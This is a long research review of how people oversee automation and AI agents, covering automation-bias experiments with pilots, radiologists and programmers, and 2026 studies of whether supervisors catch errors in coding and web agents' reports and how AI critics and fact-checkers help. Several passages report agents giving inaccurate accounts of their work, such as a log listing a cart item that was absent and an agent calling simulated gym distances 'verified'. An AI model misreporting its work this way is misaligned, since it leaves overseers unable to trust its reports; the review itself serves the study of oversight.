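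When the system's reliability stayed constant, volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught nearly all the faults, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

This result seems to conflict with Mackworth's, since his volunteers also had only one task and still got worse. The difference may be that a gauge drifting out of range is easier to see than a slightly longer jump of a pointer. The volunteers in the flight simulation could see the faults when nothing else needed their attention, but missed them when they were busy and the automation had given them no recent reason to worry. They weren't necessarily negligent, because checking a reliable machine less often can be a sensible use of time. The results suggest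 that people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it behaves consistently and they have other work to do. Parasuraman and Riley also list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the things that affect how well people monitor it.

### Checklists that tick themselves

An aircraft's electronic checklist is the closest early equivalent of a machine-written status report. The crew confirms each item on a paper checklist, but an electronic one can sense the state of the aircraft and mark items as done, so the crew reads the machine's report that a step is complete. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, warned that systems that track skipped items may solve some problems and create others.

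One study tested professional flight crews in a simulated engine emergency. The crews had to decide whether to shut down an engine, with conflicting evidence about which one was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews using a checklist that sensed the aircraft's state automatically shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist. Crews also discussed fewer pieces of information as the checklist became more automated. Only a few crews took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop in discussion suggests that automation did harm by giving crews less reason to collect evidence themselves, which left them with less to check the machine's version against.

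Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues later distinguished omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, from commission errors, in which a person takes a wrong action that the machine advised. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, began with the question of whether people are less vigilant with automation than without it. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students flew a simple simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid and some without. The researchers told the students, correctly, that the gauges were always right. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to point out a problem and sometimes recommended the wrong action.

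When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time, even though their gauges showed it was wrong.

The 59% result is probably more important for people who read summaries. Students who saw only the gauges did nearly perfectly, so the problems were easy to notice. Many students who had the aid took the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

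Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). During the test, a message falsely warned of an engine fire, with none of the usual accompanying signs. Every pilot who saw the message shut down the engine. Afterwards, pilots said that a message alone would not be enough evidence of a fire, yet many of them remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. If readers of AI reports behave the same way, asking them afterwards what they checked would be unreliable.

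### Does a second person or accountability help?

Aircraft have two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better than Individuals?* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, compared pairs of students with students working alone. The pairs were just as likely to miss problems that the automated aid didn't report and to follow its wrong advice. The researchers later found the same with professional pilots. A second person helps most when looking at different evidence, but in these experiments both people had the same aid.

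Studies of accountability had mixed results. Students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 study, telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may improve checking, or careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible.

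In the study of pairs, teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One would expect this, because a trained person can question the advice a system gives but has nothing specific to question when it gives none.

### Counting what people looked at

Most of these experiments recorded whether people caught an error. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) also measured how much people checked before they accepted an answer. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could verify a diagnosis by opening displays of the raw data. The researchers knew which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis, so they could compare what each person opened with what a full check required.

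Participants generally opened less information than they needed to check the aid's diagnoses. Near the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. But some who had checked too little still avoided the error. Bahner and colleagues concluded that commission errors, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice, are a possible but not inevitable result of complacency. Counting errors alone therefore understates the problem, because skipping a check usually doesn't lead to an error.

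All the participants knew that the aid could fail, and half of them also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the raw data than the others, although their checking was still incomplete. Experiencing a failure seems to affect behaviour more than hearing that one is possible.

A method like this needs a list of everything a full check would include. A list based on the invoicing report's three claims would leave out the rounding rule.

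### Why looking isn't always enough

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and argues that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays a central role in both. Earlier researchers had mostly treated automation bias as a faulty decision rule, roughly "do what the machine says". On the attention account, the trouble often starts earlier, when a person with several tasks gives less attention to whatever seems to be going well. Since the automation is usually right, nothing bad happens, which seems to justify the reduced attention and makes the next check less likely. A visible failure interrupts this cycle, at least for a while.

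The account explains why monitoring in the flight simulation got much worse only when people had other tasks, and why changes in the automation's reliability kept them alert. It also allows for people who look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. In later experiments by Manzey's group, some participants opened all the readings they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The officers of the Royal Majesty seem to have done something similar. The NTSB concluded that they had read the coordinates without paying attention to the letters that marked them as unreliable.

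That matters for measuring how carefully someone reads an AI's report. A log may show that a reviewer opened the diff and scrolled to the end, but it can't show whether she compared the diff with the report's claims.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, training did reduce commission errors in the study of pairs, and people who had experienced failures checked more in the study by Bahner and colleagues. These results fit the weaker claim that training reduces the problem without removing it.

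### Radiologists with wrong advice

Most of this evidence comes from cockpits and control panels, but in 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists, who interpret evidence for a living, would resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the experiment. The 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for what a breast scan shows. Each scan came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system but the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

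| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Sánchez cautions that the figures can't be applied directly to practice, because the readings had no consequences for patients and the AI made mistakes far more often than systems in clinical use do. The effect of a lower error rate is hard to predict, because radiologists would have fewer chances to be misled but also less reason to be suspicious when a mistake appeared.

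The comparison also doesn't isolate the harm done by bad advice, because the gap between the two columns includes the benefit of good suggestions as well as the damage from wrong ones. Some of the misleading cases may have been harder to begin with.

In a smaller study, also described by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases, once with AI prompts marking suspicious areas and once without. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. These specialists had the whole image in front of them but made the same kind of omission errors as Skitka's students. The researchers had included more AI errors than a normal screening list would contain, so the size of the drop may be different in practice.

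Trusting people can lead to the same errors. In another experiment, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. The master of the Royal Majesty likewise believed his officers. What researchers call automation bias may partly be an ordinary willingness to trust a source that is usually right.

One trial more closely resembles the task of reading a written account. Forty-four physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, researchers had planted serious errors in the model's suggestions on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course didn't fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how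 much the course helped.

### From instruments to prose

Some of these findings apply to AI-written accounts with little change. Like the light at Three Mile Island, "All tests pass" in the invoicing report was true but did not establish what the reader cared about. The plant's engineers could in principle have connected a light to a sensor on the valve. A team can similarly require a test with a discounted invoice, but no single check covers everything that "fixed" might mean.

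The findings on omissions also seem likely to apply to summaries. The students, the pilots and the screening readers all worked with a machine that did not mention everything it should have. A summary that omits a fact poses the same risk, and its reader usually has less chance of noticing, because the students had working gauges to check, while someone who reads only the summary has nothing to check it against.

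The vigilance decrement applies less directly to reading reports, because a report stays on the screen and the reader can return to it, while an operator has to catch a signal before it disappears. A programmer who reads one report also doesn't have to stay alert for hours. Someone who approves 40 reports a day, nearly all of them fine, may be closer to the position of Mackworth's volunteers, but none of these experiments tested that.

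The biggest difference is that operators usually know what a failure would look like, such as a gauge out of range or a valve open when it should be shut. The volunteers in the flight simulation were looking for a short list of faults, and the students knew which instruments to trust. A written account can be wrong about almost anything, and recognising an error may take as much knowledge as doing the work. Readers of summaries may therefore catch fewer errors than the detection rates in these experiments suggest. But prose contains specific statements that can clash with what a reader already knows, and understanding a sentence takes more thought than glancing at a light. We can't tell from the older research which effect is stronger.

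Mosier's argument about cockpits in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* helps explain why reading is a weak check. Pilots once judged their situation largely by looking outside, but in a modern cockpit they mostly have to work out whether the information on their displays is consistent, which takes analysis more than intuition. Checking for consistency works when the displays draw on different sources, because a fault in one will show up as a disagreement with another. Aboard the Royal Majesty, the chart, the map and the silent alarm all agreed because they shared the same faulty data.

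The sentences in an AI-written report usually come from a single source too, so a careful reader could check them against each other, find no contradictions, and become more confident in the report.

The ship's receiver displayed the letters SOL and DR when it lost data, though nobody noticed them. An AI-written report may have no such signal. A language model can describe work it did and work it only planned in the same confident tone. Without a visible failure, people can be wrong without feeling unsure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed in *Looks Fine to Me* that programmers were often highly confident while missing a coding agent's hidden defects.

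## Do people notice errors when they read an agent's own account of its work?

People miss many of the errors. Several experiments published in 2026 gave people an agent's finished work along with its trace, its closing message or the results of automatic checks, then counted the faults they caught. With an ordinary display and nothing flagging the faults, people caught about half at best, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In some studies they missed faults because the account was false, while in others they missed them even though everything they needed was on the screen.

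### Three errands on the web

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the first of their three studies on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets a user watch and steer an agent as it works in a web browser. The 12 participants worked for a large technology company and knew about agents, but had never used this one. Each ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people supervise an agent while doing other things. The researchers counted how often the person and the agent together reached a wrong result, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

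| Errand | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log recorded three items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the site's appetizer section |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it |

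The participant with the wrong cart had asked for garlic puffs and fries as well as the pizza. They believed the log even though a panel beside it showed the browser.

The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three of those participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this. Magentic-UI asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at that moment. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to get them.

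Some participants noticed a problem but did nothing about it, so a wrong result doesn't always mean that the person missed the error. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was probably good enough, which may be a sensible decision about a recipe list.

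The failure counts also mix the agent's mistakes with the person's. A careless user with a perfect agent would have had no wrong results, and the researchers chose errands that sometimes caused errors. The study therefore shows how errors get past people, but 10 failures in 12 is not an estimate of how often that happens in ordinary use.

### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake and colleagues measured detection more directly by planting faults in an agent's code. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with the agent, such as totalling gym members' charges or merging overlapping class times. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it contained a silent defect but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing in the work. In the remaining two, the code failed those checks and a comment explained the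 problem.

Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants readily spotted the faults that made the checks fail, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged two back-to-back classes because one ended when the other began. A different set of defects could easily have produced an overall rate well above or below 39%.

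More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though participants rated their own skill, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed multi-step tasks to an AI agent were not detectably better at catching its mistakes than people who seldom did.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the code after finding the defect, so the figures don't show that participants would have caught the defects they missed if they had looked for five more minutes.

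### One success later

Research on pilots and plant operators suggests that a visible failure makes people check more carefully for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues could look for the same effect because task order varied between participants. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

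The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from only six. If the order had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.046), and with one more catch in the smaller group the result would probably no longer have been statistically significant. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But they found no overall benefit from having seen a failure, since participants fixed 39% of the silent defects before one and 40% of those after. The researchers call the evidence for a quick decay suggestive.

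A larger improvement followed a different kind of feedback, in which, after three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had worked. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this and 18 of 35 afterwards. They did not check more often in the second half, but more of their checks addressed something that could really go wrong. One participant, who had been sure that all three of their solutions were right, began to suspect a trap in the questions. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the study had no comparison group without the feedback.

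### Feeling careful

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had failed to fix a silent defect. In the first half of the session, average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect (4.30) than when they didn't (4.12). After feedback showed them that work they had approved was faulty, participants caught more defects, but they remained almost as confident when they missed one.

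Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. A supervisor might therefore learn something from noticing that she has checked less than usual, though finding a bug probably also makes people feel they were thorough.

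The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it, but inactivity did. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% on tasks where they didn't, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable signal.

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 other regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or they were short of time. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had checked less, for example when an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Checking less can be a reasonable choice, but people who don't realise they have stopped checking can't weigh the risk.

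*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which people who used an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into steering it introduced fewer vulnerabilities. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to be sceptical, so the sceptics may have been better programmers to begin with.

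### What people take as proof

Passing checks were the most common substitute for evidence in the programming study. One participant ran the supplied tests and the required check and explained, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Both had passed, but neither covered refunds. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capitalization, which was a requirement, so they tested it themselves and the code failed.

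Several people left the checking to the agent, asking it to "check" its code, handle the edge cases or write tests, which they then ran. An agent can write good tests, but the person running them still has to know what they cover. Otherwise a passing result shows only that the code does whatever the agent chose to test.

People can also take a plausible result as proof that it is correct. Several participants in the aquarium study concentrated on the final answer, which catches errors when the answer is absurd. But an estimated youth price doesn't look absurd, because an estimate is meant to be close to what a person would expect.

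People also trusted work because the steps that produced it looked sensible. In a later study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted wrong answers often gave this reason. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." But an agent can still make mistakes while following a sensible plan, such as visiting the right website but missing the section it needed. Other participants were reassured because the display showed evidence for every requirement they could think of. Some checked the arithmetic, which was easy to verify, but missed an error elsewhere in the same answer.

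Each of these cues has some value. Checks that pass rule out some bugs, and a process that makes no sense is a good reason to reject an answer. People make mistakes when they treat a cue as evidence for more than it covers, and nothing on the screen shows them what it doesn't cover.

### When people see only the result

Many users never look at the steps. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people who used AI agents every week finished runs that each contained an error. In one version, participants saw a chat window with the original prompt, a checklist of completed steps and the final output. They judged correctly whether the task had succeeded in seven of 23 sessions, which is worse than chance. They rated their understanding of what the agent had done at 3.88 out of 5 but answered only 57% of the questions about it correctly.

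Every run had a fault, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 23 out of 23. The seven correct judgments therefore show how often participants caught faults, but the study can't show how often they would have rejected sound work. Participants did better when they could also open a diagram of the run, making 15 correct judgments in 23 sessions. This suggests that they missed some faults because they lacked information about the process.

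Two of the four errors that participants could encounter were in the prompt, which the agent followed. In one, a user wanted relevant news articles summarised in a chat channel and the rest stored in a spreadsheet, but the prompt swapped the two groups. An honest and complete report of that run would have matched the prompt, so a reader could have found the mistake only by comparing the report with what the user wanted.

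Sometimes a person can see that the result is wrong but can't tell why. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had an agent write code to build a 3D scene with a house, some trees and one or two cars. A human evaluator saw only the finished picture and told the agent what was wrong with it. In one sequence, the trees and cars were missing because the agent's code checked every object for collisions with everything else, including the ground. Every placement therefore counted as a collision, and the program ran out of time.

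The evaluator reported the missing objects. The agent rewrote its placement code but left the house out of the collision checks, so objects overlapped it. The evaluator reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into the checks, and the trees and cars disappeared again. Every comment was accurate, but the evaluator could not tell from the picture that the ground was the cause.

The researchers ran the agent ten times at each of three levels of instruction detail, and no run produced a fully correct scene. When they told the agent at the start to leave the ground out of the collision checks, it produced a correct scene within three rounds in each of three tests. Whoever wrote that instruction already knew the cause, so the tests show that the missing information mattered but not how an ordinary user would have found it. The study had only one evaluator and one kind of task.

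### Not looking and not understanding

A person can miss a fault by not looking in the right place, or by looking at it without recognising it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did on each silent-defect task and counted where the 43 failures occurred.

| How far the participant got | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
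| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. (The number of misses with high confidence is also 34, by coincidence.) In 28 of those 34 cases, participants did some checking beyond the minimum. The billing defect shows why this was not enough. Rerunning the example would not have exposed the defect, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, though that sounds relevant. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

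The table probably understates how often people failed to understand the code. Someone who read the faulty line and saw nothing wrong with it would leave no record of that, and would be counted among the people who checked only in a general way. One participant said they understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the code after running the tests.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on understanding because its participants could see all the information they needed. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. The 86 participants, who could all read Python, saw a short function they could assume was correct, along with an AI-written assertion about it. They had to say whether the assertion described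 the function accurately.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. The widest gap involved a function that returns the items two lists share, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates, so it would have rejected some right answers. About 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion for this function, but only 10% saw that the incorrect one was wrong. Participants who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 seconds for those who correctly rejected one.

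Some of the assertions came with an explanation in plain English, which is closer to the accounts that most supervisors read. The explanations didn't improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people more confident than no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete explanations and 63% with none. That difference could be chance, but people were significantly less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones. An incomplete explanation is like a summary with a missing fact, and here it seems to have made readers think they understood something they didn't.

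Unlike the silent-defect study, this one found no sign that programming experience helped. This may be because people have to think of a good test to find a silent defect, but not to judge an assertion. The skill groups in the silent-defect study were small, though, so its estimate of how much skill matters is not very reliable. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make different mistakes.

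In the Microsoft errands, people mostly missed errors because they didn't look. The person with the wrong cart could have caught the mistake without any expertise by glancing at the other panel and counting two items. Three people did look and recognized that the youth price was an estimate, but they still couldn't get the correct figure from the agent.

### When the account is at fault

The cart entry in the log was false, and the participant believed it. With the silent defects, the message that the checks had passed was true, but the code was faulty and participants failed to test it. None of these experiments measured how often readers catch a false claim planted in an agent's closing report.

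There is better evidence on how much reports leave out. Xu and colleagues had models answer questions about a coding agent's run from its reports alone. Only 52.0% of the answers were right, compared with about 94% when the agent itself answered. Even on the 30 tasks where the agent had repaired the code, the gap at the end of the run was almost 35 percentage points. A supervisor could not have recovered the missing information by reading the reports more closely. The test did not use human readers, though, and some of the questions concerned details, such as exact identifiers, that a supervisor might not need.

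Agents also report success when their own records contradict it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. In one case, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

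An agent can make a false report of this kind without intending to deceive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* explains that an agent writes its progress messages from its current context, the text it is working from. This may include old test output, a checklist it has already ticked, or a summary of an earlier attempt. If that material is out of date, the agent can write "done" consistently with its context and still be wrong about the files. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty and that errors usually came to light only when users inspected the output.

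Reading the full record would have exposed the error in the gym report, but it takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people needed about 20 hours to mark the steps that mattered in 96 fairly short runs by web agents, or roughly 12 minutes of work per run. Few people would spend that long checking a list of gyms. Asking where the distances came from would be quicker, but a reader who sees the word "verified" has no reason to ask.

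## Does an AI-written review help people judge the work?

If a second AI system reviews the agent's work first and remarks that the distances in its report on the gyms look made up, the supervisor can check where those distances came from, which is much quicker than rereading the whole run. But the review may also be wrong, so the supervisor has to judge it as well as the work.

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether AI-written reviews help people judge work better. People usually do better with an AI's help than without it, but they seldom do better than they would by accepting the AI's conclusions.

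### Pointing people to flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries. People who saw the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, in summaries with ordinary mistakes and in ones that human writers had made misleading on purpose. The models predate ChatGPT and are far weaker than current ones.

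Researchers hope that people can recognise a flaw once someone points to it, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives this some support, since most participants who missed a silent defect had never seen the evidence that would have exposed it.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find bugs, and it caught more of them than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also invented bugs, and it invented more when it was set to be more thorough. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone and caught about as many real ones. The people therefore mostly removed false alarms, which saves time but does not help find the bugs CriticGPT missed. CriticGPT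 is now more than two years old, and newer AI reviewers catch more.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

A team can have people review only some of the cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind let an AI fact-checker settle the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. Their study is the most detailed test so far of how a person and an AI reviewer can share a job.

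Each rater read one sentence from an answer by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and decided whether it was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had already labeled each sentence, and the majority label was treated as correct. The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained for the job. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict.

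The researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors. They took the majority verdict as the AI's answer and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs (about the average number per sentence) said "accurate", the confidence would be 61%. This confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

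Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using the human majority's answer on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

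That gain is modest, and this kind of routing limits how large it can be. The AI was right about 92% of the time on the 1,638 sentences that people would never see, which leaves about 125 wrong verdicts. Even if raters had judged the other 280 perfectly, total accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. The team also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which it measured the result, which probably inflated the figure slightly, though a range of other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone.

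Routing needs a confidence score that falls when the AI is likely to be wrong. The invoicing agent's report didn't include one, and asking the agent how sure it was might not produce a good one. The score in these experiments came from repeating the whole check dozens of times and seeing how often the results agreed.

### Evidence without a verdict

The 280 uncertain sentences are also where an AI's help is riskiest, since it is wrong on about two in five of them. To find out what kind of help to give, the researchers recruited ten groups of about 72 people each through Prolific, a site for hiring study participants. One group worked without the AI. Eight saw different selections from the checker's output, which could include its search results, chosen quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The tenth saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that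 it was not. Everyone who saw AI output was also warned that it could be misleading.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.

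Search results with quotes were the only display that raised overall accuracy significantly. They helped when the AI was right and didn't measurably hurt when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score also over-relied on the AI. Raters who saw only a verdict did slightly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance.

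The two opposing write-ups didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't improve accuracy either. They contained twice as much text as any other display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored them. Search results without selected quotes also made no difference to accuracy, although raters spent longest on them. The AI seems to have helped by picking out the relevant passages.

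Raters can copy a verdict, but they have to decide for themselves what quotes show. In this system the quotes were also more trustworthy than the AI's reasoning and verdict, because software checked that each quote appeared word for word in the search results. A quote could still be irrelevant or come from a bad website, but the AI could not have made it up.

The evidence that the quotes display helps is weaker than it looks in the table. With nine displays compared against no help, one result at p = 0.023 could easily be luck. The quotes display also did significantly better than only two of the others, the verdict with a confidence score and the pair of opposing write-ups. The evidence that showing reasoning with a verdict does harm is stronger (p < 0.001).

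### Practice removes the benefit

The researchers then collected more ratings with the quotes display to take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined system to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. But this round was open to anyone who had taken part before, and the unaided ratings came from the first round, so some of the two-point gain may be due to practice.

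A third round suggests that much of it did. By then, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The combined system scored about the same with unaided people (90.3%) as with people who saw the quotes (90.5%). Showing raters the checker's complete output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for raters who saw none of the output.

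Routing by confidence therefore helped with both novice and practised raters, while the quotes helped only the novices. Someone who reviews the same kind of work every day is probably more like the raters in the third round than those in the first.

Paying for accuracy made little difference. In a side experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. The bonus somewhat improved unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them. Similarly, older research found that telling pilots they would be accountable did not make them significantly less likely to follow faulty automation.

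### Researching an answer after reading it

The fact-checkers who did best did not see the AI's verdict, but supervisors usually do, because an agent's report normally states its conclusion. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed people an AI's conclusions on questions that few could answer unaided, covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first half of 2023, so they made mistakes that current models might not.

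In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers arranged the questions so that the model's answers were right on exactly three of each person's four. The chat raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers, which is a statistically significant difference from 71%.

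Half the participants first read two arguments written by the AI, one for each option. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It seemed to help on the questions where the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants still answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model argued for the correct answer this time, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. These 40 participants were checking for consistency, which works on a confused model but would reveal much less if the model had a consistent mistaken belief or was deliberately hiding something.

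The second study gave people more time and access to the web. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, estimated again, then researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

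After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants scored 74% without the list of suggested questions and 73% with it. They would have scored 75% by always trusting GPT-4, without doing any research. In the first wave of recruits, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in a second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer. Experts who reviewed the suggested questions thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert to something useful.

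Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This happened in the second wave too, where each mistake cost money. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour information that fits what one already believes. An AI's explanation usually contains many claims, most of them true even when the conclusion is false, so someone who looks up three of the true ones will feel that the answer is well supported.

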